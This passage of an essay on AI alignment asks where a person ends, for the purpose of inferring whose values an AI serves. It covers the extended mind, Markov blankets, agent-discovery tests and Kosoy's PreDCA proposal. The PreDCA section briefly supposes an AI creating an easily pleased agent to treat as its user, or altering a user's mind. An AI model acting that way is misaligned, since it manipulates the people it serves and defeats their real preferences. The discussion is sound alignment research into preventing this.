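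The distinction matters for alignment. Ku's scores might show that Otto+ has a more coherent decision algorithm than Otto, with fewer gaps and better choices. But if Otto+ is a different agent, the investigator has learned what Otto+ values, and an AI that served those values might not be serving Otto. A good score for a larger system therefore doesn't prove that the person extends that far, and someone has to decide separately whose values the AI is meant to serve.

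Philosophers disagree about whether the mind extends beyond the body. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 952 answered the question about the extended mind. Of these, 51 per cent accepted the idea or leaned towards it, and 37 per cent leaned against it. On a separate question, about whether the content of thoughts depends on things outside the thinker, 58 per cent favoured externalism and 26 per cent favoured internalism. The extended mind question offered only yes or no, so the results do not show how many of those who said yes would include desires, or would agree that Otto himself extends.

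The table applies the criteria to a hormone that affects a man's mood, to Otto's notebook, and to a wife who remembers her husband's appointments. The verdicts on the hormone are mostly extrapolations, because these philosophers were writing about tools and people. None of the criteria covers settings, though a hormone may be best described as one.

| Criterion | Hormone | Otto's notebook | Wife |
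|---|---|---|---|
| Parity and the four conditions (Clark and Chalmers) | Unclear, because it holds no information for the man to endorse | Inside | Inside only if the couple are unusually interdependent |
| Underived content and brain-like causes (Adams and Aizawa) | Probably outside, unless its level naturally represents something | Outside | Outside: her thoughts have underived content, but they are hers |
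| Persisting, integrated mechanisms (Rupert) | The glands that produce it are good candidates | Usually outside; borderline if he uses it for everything | Outside |
| Functionalism loose enough for Martians (Sprevak, who rejects it) | Inside if it has a role in his thinking | Inside, along with books he has never opened | Inside |
| Occurrent states only (Gertler) | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Mutual manipulability (Craver, Kaplan) | Inside if his deciding also changes the hormone level | Inside, if we grant that it can be a part | Inside, if we grant that she can be a part |
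| Scaffolding (Sterelny) | Not the kind of case it addresses | Outside, as support | Outside, as support |
| Degrees of integration (Heersmink) | Not the kind of case it addresses | Highly integrated | Depends on the task |
| Extended mind without extended self | Unclear | Part of Otto+, not of Otto | Part of the couple, not of her husband |

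## Finding the boundary by statistical dependence

Most of the philosophers' criteria require someone to judge whether a thing plays the right role in a person's thinking. A statistical test might avoid that judgement. The parts of a person affect one another all the time, while much of the outside world affects them only through the senses. A long record of which quantities vary together might therefore show where the person ends.

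The usual tool for this is the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 in his work on reasoning from uncertain evidence. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm example. The alarm goes off when it detects movement, which may come from a burglar or the neighbour's cat, but a power surge can also set it off. Two neighbours have promised to phone the owner if they hear it.

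Suppose the owner wants to know whether anything moved in the house. The blanket around "movement" contains its possible causes (the burglar and the cat), its effect (the alarm) and the other cause of that effect (the surge). The surge is included because, once the owner knows the alarm went off, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely. An owner who knows all four learns nothing more about movement from the neighbours' calls.

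Write z for the variables inside, b for the blanket and s for everything outside. The condition is

p(z, s | b) = p(z | b) p(s | b).

It follows that p(z | b, s) = p(z | b), so someone who knows the blanket cannot predict the inside any better by also studying the outside. In a graph of causes like the one for the alarm, every set of variables has a blanket, even an odd set such as the cat and one neighbour's phone call, so finding a blanket is not enough to identify a person.

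The neuroscientist Karl Friston adapted the idea to living things by sorting variables into four groups. Internal variables are inside the blanket and external variables are outside it. Sensory variables are the part of the blanket that external variables affect directly. Active variables are the rest of the blanket, and they typically affect things outside it. If we treat a man's brain as internal, the cells of his retina are sensory, the nerves to his muscles are active, and the weather is external. But we could also treat his whole body as internal, or his body and his notebook, and sort the other variables accordingly.

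### One edge or many

In *The self-evidencing brain*, Hohwy argues that the mind is in the brain. He assumes a theory on which everything the brain does serves to reduce the error between the sensory input it predicts and the input it gets. The brain can do this by revising its predictions, which is perception, or by changing the input through action. It can never check its predictions against the world directly, so Hohwy puts the mind's boundary between the evidence the brain has and the hidden causes it must infer. On this view, the mind begins at the receptors that respond to the outside world, the position of the limbs and the state of the organs. It ends mainly in the spinal cord, where predictions about the limbs set off movements. Hohwy identifies this boundary with a Markov blanket.

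On Hohwy's view, notebooks, other people and most of the body are outside the mind. A woman can take her phone out of a drawer only because her brain models the phone, the things on top of it and her own fingers. Hohwy takes this as a reason to count all of them as hidden causes. Her adrenal glands would be outside her mind in the same way as her phone.

Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, agrees that Markov blankets exist but denies that any of them is special. A cell has one, as do an organ made of cells and the whole animal. He sees no reason to stop at the skin or to expect a blanket to stay in the same place.

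Hohwy objects that a notebook does not exchange predictions and errors with the brain, so it is unclear how it could be part of the process that makes up the mind. Clark answers that the parts of a system need not work the way the whole does. Some birds swallow stones that help grind food in the gizzard. The stones are inert, but they are part of how the bird stays alive. They are also inside the bird, unlike the saucepan in Sterelny's comparison between thinking and digestion. Clark therefore adds the example of a spider's web, which is outside the spider but still belongs to the system that feeds it.

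Hohwy also holds that the boundary must enclose whatever reduces error in the long run. A gun helps a man reduce error when he shoots a tiger, but only briefly. Over a lifetime, Hohwy thinks, the system that keeps error low is most likely just the organism. Clark replies that a caterpillar survives by turning into a butterfly, even though no single arrangement of blankets lasts through the change. People similarly adopt glasses, notebooks and phones, and with practice come to use them fluently. Clark concludes that a lasting agent is a process that keeps rebuilding its own boundary. He anticipates the objection that genes direct the caterpillar's changes but don't direct a man to buy a phone, and answers that learning is part of our inheritance too. His answer removes the demand for a permanent boundary, but it doesn't establish when a new phone has become part of the agent.

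Hohwy's last objection is that Otto's brain contains beliefs about his notebook. If the notebook is also part of Otto's mind, there seem to be two overlapping agents, one that includes the notebook and one that has to find out about it. Clark compares the notebook to a blind man's cane, which extends what the man can sense while he uses it and becomes one more thing to look for when he loses it. On this view there is one agent whose limits move. The comparison works less well when Otto reads an address in his notebook while worrying about leaving it on the bus, because the cane is in use at one time and lost at another, whereas Otto is using the notebook and thinking about it at the same time.

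Hohwy does not think his arguments are conclusive, but he has another explanation of why the notebook seems special. Otto's brain expects the notebook to be precise, so it relies on the notebook about as heavily as other people rely on memory. On this explanation, Otto's behaviour does not require us to count the notebook as part of his mind. A defender of Clark's view can describe the same behaviour using a boundary that includes the notebook, and the statistics are the same either way.

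Clark himself makes this point with an experiment by Havas and colleagues, who used Botox to stiffen people's faces and then gave them emotional sentences to read, such as one saying that their closest friend was in hospital. The stiff-faced readers were slower. Moving the face seems to help in understanding the sentence, but it may be part of the understanding or only an input to it. According to Clark, asking whether the face is inside the mind's Markov blanket only restates the question, because several blankets are available. He thinks the choice depends on what we want to explain. That may be good enough in cognitive science, where different researchers can choose differently, but for value extraction we have to settle on one blanket.

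### Contour lines and rivers

Bruineberg and colleagues think that much of this dispute comes from confusing two meanings of "blanket". A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a model that helps a scientist work out which variables to consider. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, like the membrane of a cell. They compare a Pearl blanket to a contour line on a map, which doesn't represent a physical line on the ground, and a Friston blanket to a river on the map, which represents a real river. They call it a reification fallacy to treat a feature of the model as a feature of the world, and they find this fallacy in Hohwy, who writes that the agent disappears if its blanket breaks down.

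They trace the slide to a simulation that Friston published in 2013. It begins with a soup of particles that repel and attract one another at short range. A third of them cannot exert any electrochemical force on the others. The particles settle into a blob. Friston then tabulates which particles affect which electrochemically, picks out the eight most densely connected and calls them internal. The blanket consists of the particles that affect these eight, the particles the eight affect, and any other particles that affect those. Everything else is external. When he colours the particles by group, the blanket forms a ring around the internal ones that looks like a cell membrane.

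The ring is partly a result of Friston's choices. He set the number of internal particles at eight, left the mechanical forces out of the table, and chose a threshold for counting two particles as connected. A different threshold would have given a different table. Because the forces work only at short range, a group of neighbouring particles was always likely to have a ring of other neighbours around it. Similarly, an investigator who picked some closely connected brain cells, called them internal and worked outwards would already have decided roughly where the person is.

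Bruineberg and colleagues consider Clark more careful than most because he says only that a blanket in the model indicates some kind of boundary in the world. They have little objection to this claim, though it assumes that the model matches the world closely. Anyone who wants to use the blanket to settle where an agent ends must add philosophical premises, and the answer then depends mostly on those premises.

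The paper appeared with more than thirty commentaries. Menary and Gillett (2022), in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, agree with it but want a stronger conclusion. They argue that neither kind of blanket can settle the debate about the extended mind, even when we distinguish the two. Another commentator accepts that blankets give no single boundary but doesn't see this as a failure, because we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to supply one. This commentator adds that the further assumptions needed to choose a boundary are not arbitrary just because they come from outside the mathematics.

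Both positions can be right. The extra assumptions may be reasonable, but in value extraction someone has to write them down and defend them, because the mathematics works equally well with other assumptions.

### An agent that turns left or right

It is also hard to draw a blanket around an agent whose movements depend on what happens around it. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, published an argument for this that he credits to his colleague Sam Eisenstat. Suppose we model the world as a grid of places and times, with a variable for what is happening at each. We can draw a blanket around an agent that sits still or moves on a fixed course, but not around one that turns left if it hears a bell and right if it doesn't. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, chosen for the whole model before we know whether the bell rings, so it can't contain all of this agent and nothing else. If it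 includes only the places on the left, it misses the agent when the bell is silent, and if it includes both sides, it also includes places where the agent isn't.

We could avoid this by giving the agent its own variables, such as one for each of its neurons, wherever the neurons are. Demski replied that we could do so only if we had already picked out the agent as a single thing, and then we would not need a blanket to find it. Anatomists have already picked out the brain, so a modeler can keep track of one as its owner moves, but they did not use a blanket to find its boundary.

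John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow, because Demski had assumed that a blanket must be a set of points in the original causal graph. Wentworth said a blanket can consist of any variables that make one part of the world independent of another, including new variables defined in terms of the original ones. For example, the temperature of someone's skin is a single variable, even though its value depends on conditions at different places as the person moves. Wentworth still thought Demski's argument had exposed a gap, because the simplest version of the idea doesn't specify where the agent is.

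Demski added a note to his argument conceding that he had unnecessarily assumed that blankets must fit neatly onto a causal model. He also pointed out that without this assumption, variables that we define freely may have no clear place in the chain of causes, which makes it hard to say which are inputs to the agent and which are its actions. Ku's matching test can't be applied until the variables have been sorted in this way.

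Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, raises a related difficulty. Unlike machines, organisms continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries and their other parts. She concludes that no organism has a stable blanket.

### Searching for agents in raw data

Gunnar Zarncke wrote a program that looks for agents in a table of numbers without being told what any of the numbers stand for. Since every real boundary leaks, he does not require perfect independence. He allows the inside and the outside to share a small amount of information, ε, beyond what the blanket accounts for. The program works as follows:

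1. It filters the variables by how active they are.
2. It measures how much information each pair of variables shares, and uses this to group them into N clusters.
3. It tests whether each cluster has a blanket, up to the tolerance ε.
4. If the test fails, it reduces N, so that the clusters become larger, and goes back to the second step.
5. When the test succeeds, it labels the variables of each cluster as sensory, active or internal, and treats all other variables as external to that cluster.

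The test looks one moment ahead. Write I, S, A and E for the internal, sensory, active and external variables now, and I′ and E′ for the internal and external variables at the next moment. The condition is

P(I′, E′ | I, S, A) = P(I′ | I, S, A) P(E′ | I, S, A).

Zarncke tested the program on simulated agents, simple controllers in a shared environment. It could find them, but it quickly merged them into one when they interacted or used the same resources. This happens because, if two agents affect each other by a route that the candidate blanket doesn't cover, each carries information about the other, so the test fails and the program repeats it with fewer, larger clusters. Zarncke thinks the result makes sense, since such agents are not as independent as a small ε requires. He suspects that the useful boundary is leakier and lies where an agent can respond effectively to its inputs.

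This is a serious failure for value extraction. Husbands interact with their wives, managers with their assistants, and some people with an AI system all day. If a program merged such a pair into one system, an extraction procedure might find a single set of preferences where there are two people who disagree. Raising ε would help keep them separate, but it could also split one person into pieces, and the data don't determine which value of ε is correct.

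The program also merged agents that behaved identically. If solar panels all respond to the sun in the same way, it treats them as one agent, even if they are far apart. It also needed many samples because it tended to mislabel variables that rarely changed. Zarncke rewrote his simulated agents to remove rare changes. A person's deepest commitments may hardly change during a recording. A woman's refusal to betray a friend might never vary, so a program that begins by filtering for activity could discard it.

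Zarncke lists further obstacles to using the method on real data. An unrecorded common cause can put the boundary in the wrong place, and so can an agent that learns and changes during the recording. Computation grows steeply with the number of variables. The method also needs data from inside the agents, and he notes that we cannot look into humans in that way.

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, deal with some of these problems, above all movement. Zarncke's program gives a variable one label for the whole recording. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm labels each small element as part of an object, its boundary or its environment, and it can change the label from one moment to the next. In the notation used above, the algorithm looks for labels under which

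ds/dt = f₁(s, b) + noise,
db/dt = f₂(s, b, z) + noise,
dz/dt = f₃(b, z) + noise.

The inside z and the outside s both affect the boundary b, but neither affects the other directly. Many labellings may nearly fit this pattern, so the algorithm favours those that make the motion of the whole system as simple as possible.

Beck and Ramstead tested it on Newton's cradle (the row of hanging steel balls that knock against each other), a burning fuse, a chaotic system called the Lorenz attractor, and a simulated cell. It labelled the parts correctly in all four. The fuse is the most relevant case here because its flame consists of different material at every moment as it travels, so no fixed set of particles could be the flame. Friston had written in 2013 that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket. Because the labels can move, Eisenstat's agent should be no harder to follow than the flame,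 and Nave's point about rebuilt boundaries is somewhat weaker.

However, none of the four systems makes decisions. Beck and Ramstead write that a blanket merely indicates one possible way to divide a system into two interacting parts. They also count two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave in the same way, whatever happens inside. This is sensible in physics, but in value extraction it brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a person and a double with reversed wants and reversed planning would count as the same type. Even with a perfectly placed blanket, the investigator would still have to look inside it for the values.

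### A bit stored outside the brain

A small example shows what such tests can do with the hard cases. Let a brain store a fair bit, a 0 or a 1 with equal chances, somewhere outside itself and read it back later. The storing goes wrong one time in ten, and the reading never does. Call the original bit X and the stored bit M. The information that the store carries about the original is

I(X; M) = 1 − [0.1 log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 log₂(1/0.9)] ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

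An observer who knows nothing lacks one bit of information about X. After looking at the store, the observer lacks only 0.47 bits. The calculation is the same whatever the store is made of, and the table describes two possibilities.

| Variable | Hormone | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| X, the original bit | The brain registers a threat, or none | The brain settles on a plan, or against it |
| A, the outgoing signal | A signal to a gland | A movement of the hand |
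| M, the store | A high or low level in the blood | A tick or a blank |
| S, the incoming signal | The response of hormone receptors | The response of the eye |
| Y, the later brain state | The brain is on guard, or not | The brain goes ahead, or not |

Both versions have the graph

X → A → M → S → Y.

X and Y are states of the same brain, so the path leaves the brain, passes through the store and returns. Suppose A copies X exactly, the error enters between A and M, and S and Y copy M.

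Suppose we first draw the boundary around the brain. X and Y are internal, A and S form the blanket, and the store is external. Anyone who knows A and S already knows X and Y, so the store adds no information about them, and the boundary passes the test. Now suppose we move the boundary outwards to include the store. All five variables are internal, and the person's other senses and muscles form the blanket. Nothing else outside interacts with the store, so this boundary passes too. The test therefore accepts the hormone as either inside or outside, and likewise the notebook.

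A cruder test, which looks only at the present moment, gives a definite answer but not a useful one. Suppose the investigator applies it after the brain has stored the bit and before the brain reads it back. The hand is at rest and the eyes are shut, or the gland is inactive and the receptors have not yet responded. If the brain still remembers the bit, it shares 0.53 bits with the store, and the present state of the blanket accounts for none of that information. In both versions, an investigator who tolerates 0.1 bits will reject the boundary between brain and store, and one who tolerates 0.6 bits will accept it.

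Loops of this kind are a general problem for blankets. In *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, Aguilera and Buckley (2022) argue that the idea comes from graphs without loops or time, whereas living things and their surroundings constantly affect each other, which creates such widespread links that true blankets are very unusual. Beck and Ramstead avoid part of the problem by using the whole history of the boundary instead of its present state. In the example, that history includes the moment when the hand moved or the gland received its signal, which accounts for all 0.53 bits, but both boundaries then pass again.

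The two versions have the same graph and the same probabilities, so any test that uses only these must give the same result for both. Real hormones and notebooks do have different statistics. A hormone reaches many parts of the brain at once and fades by itself, while a tick stays on the page and a friend can rub it out. A test could detect these differences, but it would only be sorting stores by how widely they spread and how long they last. It would not explain why a store that spreads widely and fades is part of the person. Anyone who calls the hormone a setting and the notebook an input needs a reason that is not in the pattern of dependence.

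## Finding the boundary by intervention and description length

Correlations alone cannot distinguish a hormone from a notebook, but an experimenter can also change one thing and see what else adjusts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses experiments of this kind to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

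A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because its choice of price depends on the effects that price would have. If it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would choose a different one. A rock that happens to be the ideal size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues start from an ordinary causal model, which has a variable for each thing that happens. For each variable they add a *mechanism variable*, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. An experimenter can then change either what happens on one occasion or the rule that determines what happens.

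In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Finding the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and missing it 0. The mechanism variables are p, q and the mouse's decision rule.

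A mouse that heads right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The expected values are

V(right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,
V(left) = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30.

If the experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the two values swap, and a mouse that knows about the move will head left. Returning the cheese to q = 0.9 and making the ice so slippery that p = 0.25 has the same effect, because aiming for the left square is then the best way to reach the right one. With both changes, right is best again. Someone who watched only the original set-up might think that the mouse just likes turning right.

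The mouse has to know about the change, so the experimenter must keep the new arrangement in place over many trials, until the mouse's habits settle. A surprise change to a single trial can't show whether the mouse can adapt.

Suppose that, in a further experiment, the mouse's chance of getting the cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. The mouse will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting the cheese. Its interest in the cheese doesn't depend on any further effect in the model, so the procedure labels the cheese as what the mouse wants for its own sake.

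This is attractive for value extraction, because the same experiments identify both the chooser and its goal without examining the brain. But Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner would give the same results. A mouse that hated cheese and always planned against its own wishes would switch sides whenever the ordinary mouse did. Kenton and colleagues rule out such a mouse by assumption, since their proof that the procedure recovers the right model assumes, among other conditions, that every agent makes the best choice for its goals in every situation.

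People often don't change what they do when they learn that the consequences have changed. A man whose office has moved may drive to the old building for a week, even though he knows about the move and wants to get to work. Kenton and colleagues say their method reliably classifies people as agents, since people usually do adapt when told about such a change. That is plausible, but their proof does not cover cases like this man's.

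### Otto under the test

Otto's notebook by itself fails the definition's test for the same reason the rock does. Its only output is the writing that a reader sees, and that writing would stay the same if the city renumbered its streets and "53rd Street" became the wrong address. Otto and his notebook together pass, because when Otto hears about the renumbering, he corrects the entry and later walks to the right place.

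The first result does not show that the notebook is outside Otto's mind, because a component of a mind need not be an agent itself. Inga's stored memory of the address would also fail if we tested it apart from the rest of her brain, and so would any single neuron. The second result does not establish that the notebook is part of Otto's mind either, because Otto, his notebook and a pebble in his pocket would also pass together.

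One repair is to remove things one at a time and keep only those the system needs to keep adapting. This excludes the pebble. It also excludes the notebook if Otto sets out as soon as he hears the news, but if he goes a week later, he will have forgotten and will need the notebook to get there. The repair would also keep Otto's heart and the lamp he reads by. To exclude these, we would need a rule separating the parts of a decision-maker from the things it depends on, which is the distinction the test was supposed to provide.

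The formal version of the test sorts variables, rather than objects, into decisions, goals and everything else, and the result depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose the model contains what Otto writes, where he walks and whether he sees the exhibition. What he writes counts as a decision because he would write something different if it had a different effect (for example, if someone always added two to his street numbers). Since the writing and the walking serve the same goal, the procedure assigns both to one agent.

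Kenton and colleagues point out that when a model omits a decision, the procedure labels that decision's immediate effects as decisions. If the model leaves out Otto's act of writing and keeps only the finished entry, the ink on the page counts as a decision. When a model omits a goal, the goal's immediate causes appear as goals. If the model leaves out the exhibition, Otto seems to want to stand on 53rd Street for its own sake. The paper gives advice on choosing variables, such as picking ones that the modeller can both measure and change, but the procedure works only after someone has chosen them.

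The number of agents in a model also depends on its level of detail. In one common design for a learning program, a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" picks the action that the critic rates highest. A detailed model of this program contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser but equally accurate model contains one. Similarly, a detailed enough model of a brain might contain several agents where a coarser one contains a single person.

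### Agents that need their makers

A thermostat is a hard case for the definition. If an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room gets cold. It doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Once training ends, the program's policy is frozen, and it would behave differently only if someone retrained it. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

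An old notebook that nobody writes in any more is like the thermostat. It contains useful addresses because its writer once adapted them to his purposes.

Parts of a person may also be like this. A man's fear of heights may persist unchanged on a glass floor he knows is safe. The fear by itself would fail the test, and it might pass only together with the evolutionary process that shaped it. Including the process of creation makes sense for Kenton and colleagues, who want to detect goal-directed behaviour in AI systems, but it could be a serious error for value extraction. An investigator who widened the system until the fear made sense would find a goal such as the survival of the man's ancestors, which he may not share.

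The procedure also fails when two agents have the same goal. Kenton and colleagues apply it to an "assistance game", in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences without being able to observe them directly. Because the two share a goal, the procedure wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues leave fixing this to later work. The better an AI was aligned with its user, the harder it would be to tell the two apart with this method. Zarncke's program also merged agents, but because they interacted too much.

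### What changes when the boundary moves

Programmers who train a program to play a video game often shrink the picture before the program processes it. We can treat the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the player. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that this choice changes several of the quantities theorists use to describe the program, even though it doesn't change what the program does.

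Jiang's smallest example has two situations, A and B, which occur equally often. The only available action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell the situations apart, so it predicts 0.5 every time. If the difference between A and B belongs to the environment, the true values are 1 and 0, and the learner is wrong in both situations. If we move the boundary so that something outside the learner blurs A and B together, there is only one situation, with a random reward worth 0.5 on average, and the learner is exactly right.

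A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 with the second boundary. With the first, the guaranteed minimum is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is uninformative because the reward never falls below 0.

In more complicated problems, even the best policy depends on the boundary. Jiang considers an extreme boundary that puts all of a game's random events in its starting state, as if someone had rolled every die in advance. The best policy is then the one a player would use if they knew how each roll would turn out.

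Such a player can be useless as a teacher. Suppose a game ends with a chance at a prize, and good play earlier in the game raises that chance. Jiang redescribes the ending as two rooms that look identical to an ordinary player but have different winning actions. An expert who can tell the rooms apart always wins at the end and so has no reason to play well beforehand, which means a learner who copied the expert's earlier moves would learn nothing from them.

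According to Jiang, the value of each situation, the best policy and the best achievable score all depend on the boundary. The average score that a given policy earns does not, since one can measure it just by letting the program play.

A similar thing can happen with people. A short-sighted woman misreads the number 18 on a bus as 16 and gets on. If her eyes are outside the boundary, she received the input "16" and acted sensibly for someone who wanted the 16. If her eyes are inside, she received light from an 18 and boarded it, so either she made a mistake or she wanted the 18. A method like Ku's, which favours algorithms whose choices serve their preferences, might lean towards the explanation that she wanted the 18, and so get her destination wrong.

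In Jiang's examples, the reward is known and stays the same wherever the boundary is, so they do not show that moving the boundary changes what someone wants. But in value extraction, the wants are unknown, and the investigator infers them partly from how well they would explain the person's choices. Since the boundary affects how good those choices look, it can also affect which wants the investigator infers, though this conclusion goes beyond Jiang's result.

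### Relative to a frame

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) uses a common formal definition of an agent as any rule that turns a history of observations and actions into the next action. An environment is any rule that turns such a history into the next observation. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" therefore turns every agent into an environment and vice versa, so New York could be an agent whose actions are the sights it presents to Otto. Kenton and colleagues' test distinguishes Otto from the city because he changes his route when it stops getting him to the museum, while the streets don't rearrange themselves to affect him.

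*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also objects to the symmetry, but it places the boundary between two levels. The lower level is a single physical system, made up of a creature's body and environment and described by continuous quantities. The agent is a law governing a set of discrete states at the higher level. Ku's decision algorithm is also a higher-level description, but to find Otto's algorithm in a physical system that contains both Otto and Manhattan, we would still have to know which physical states to translate into his beliefs and preferences.

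*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes the most general claim of this kind. It argues that we can judge whether something is an agent only relative to a reference frame, which consists of four commitments. The first is a boundary around the system. The second is a way to tell whether the system is the source of its own actions, such as a choice of causal variables. The third is a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Without one, we could say that a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The fourth is a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

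They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr to illustrate the boundary. We might count a stick as part of what acts and observes, or as an object in a person's hand, depending on what the person is doing with it.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument doesn't support a claim that strong. They describe the argument as purely philosophical, and they neither define a frame mathematically nor give a formal proof. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that one might prefer frames that predict or explain more. If some frames explain more than others, the choice is not arbitrary in the ordinary sense. The speed of a car also depends on a frame of reference, but there is good reason to measure it relative to the road when enforcing a speed limit.

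For people, the argument implies that an investigator cannot find the boundary by measurement without first making some choices. It does not show that people have no real values, that a frame containing Otto's brain is no better than one containing an arbitrary set of objects, or that reasonable frames lead to very different conclusions. Otto's behavior is the same in all reasonable frames, and an investigator can be more confident in a value that appears in many frames than in one that appears only when the boundary is in a particular place.

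The kind of agent we are looking for also matters. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of Kenton and colleagues' definition under the name "functional agency", and remarks that AI researchers generally set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to human beings. A firm or a training process may have functional agency. But an AI meant to serve one of the firm's employees would still have the wrong client if it served the firm.

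### Looking for the user from the AI's side

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposes that an AI start with hypotheses about the whole universe and search them for the person it should help, rather than start with a person and ask where that person ends. Her proposal is called PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. It relies on a mathematical theory that is meant to determine, for a given hypothesis, which programs are running in the universe, which of them are agents, and what each agent's utility function is.

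The AI first looks for its *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. It then works out which of them are human and acts on some combination of their utility functions. Because only precursors count, the AI can't create an easily pleased agent and treat it as the user. If the AI altered someone's mind, only the person as they were before the change would count.

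Many people may be precursors, including distant ancestors, so Kosoy adds a way to find the user. If the AI acted at random for a moment, another agent's observations would after some time carry information about what the AI did, and that agent's actions could then affect the AI. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor for whom this loop takes the least time.

The strength of the connection matters as well as its speed, and Kosoy measures it by mutual information. Suppose the AI displays one of eight equally likely symbols, four of which come with a chime. Someone who reads the screen gains log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the AI's choice, while someone who only hears whether there was a chime gains 1 bit. Kosoy expects the user's observations to carry nearly all the information in the AI's actions. It is less certain that the AI's observations carry as much of the information in the user's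 actions, because its sensors can't detect every signal in the user's nerves. Kosoy therefore suggests setting a time limit that only the user is likely to meet, then choosing the agent with the strongest connection.

This might distinguish a user from a passer-by, but it would not settle whether the user is Otto or Otto with his notebook, because a symbol on the screen reaches both through the same pair of eyes. If the AI could write reminders straight into an electronic notebook, the larger system would receive them before Otto looked, so it would count as closer. The measure could also select an intermediary. If a manager dictated all her requests to an assistant who typed them in, the assistant would be closer to the AI than she was.

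*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* raises the more basic objection that the method does not really detect which programs are running. Take one program that tries to prove a set of axioms consistent and another that tries to derive a contradiction from them. If the first succeeds, the second can't. So a universe that runs only the first still contains information about the output of the second, and the method would count both as running. The critique notes that Kosoy has acknowledged this in discussion, and that the method finds the programs whose outputs the universe has information about. According to the critique, the problem probably can't be fixed without changing the theory substantially.

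If the critique is right, the method could mistake evidence of a person's values for a component of their decision-making system. A dead man's letters and account books contain plenty of information about what his decision algorithm produced, but nothing runs that algorithm anymore.

The critique also questions whether the AI could reliably recognise which precursors are human. Some of the AI's hypotheses might involve a hostile agent simulating its world. Kosoy would have the AI discard any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, perhaps using a rough model of human cognition. According to the critique, a rough model may not be enough, because some possible simulators would closely resemble people. It adds that such a model could describe only how humans compute, not what they are physically made of. The proposal is unfinished, and the critique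 says Kosoy is well aware of these difficulties.

### What Otto's notebook costs

Clark and Chalmers relied most on simplicity, which none of these tests uses. We can try to check their argument by counting the bits in each description of Otto.

The usual method adds two costs. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) writes the total as

L(model) + L(data | model),

where the first term is the length of the model and the second is the length of whatever the model leaves unexplained. The paper extends this measure from a bare language model to a whole system built around one, much as Clark and Chalmers extend the mind from Otto's brain to his notebook. Since the length of the shortest possible description is uncomputable, in practice one often uses a code described in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*. In this code an item with probability P costs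 −log₂ P bits, so an item that costs 40 bits has a probability of about one in a trillion.

Kenton and colleagues have two objections to defining agents by compression. The description of a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice is too short to compress. And if we count only what a system actually does, the rock in the pipe may look like an agent. The first objection doesn't apply to Otto, because he does far more than make one choice, and Ku avoids the second by considering responses to all possible inputs.

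Suppose Otto's notebook has 500 entries of 40 bits each and he looks something up 1,500 times in a year. These numbers are only illustrative. If the notebook is outside the boundary, and the description of Otto's year has to record what he reads on each occasion, the look-ups cost

1,500 × 40 = 60,000 bits.

If the notebook is inside, the description can store its contents once, for

500 × 40 = 20,000 bits.

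Putting the notebook inside saves 40,000 bits, which seems to support Clark and Chalmers. The saving is smaller if we can't predict from Otto's other states which entry he will look up. Picking out one entry from 500 takes log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits, or about 13,400 bits for all the look-ups, which raises the total to about 33,400. The description is still shorter with the notebook inside, as long as Otto consults it more than about 645 times.

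However, the comparison is unfair to the description that treats the notebook as part of Otto's surroundings. That description takes 60,000 bits only because it writes out the same entries repeatedly. It can also store the notebook's contents once and refer back to them, which would take about 33,400 bits as well. The saving comes from including a model of the notebook, and it is the same whether we label the notebook "Otto" or "environment".

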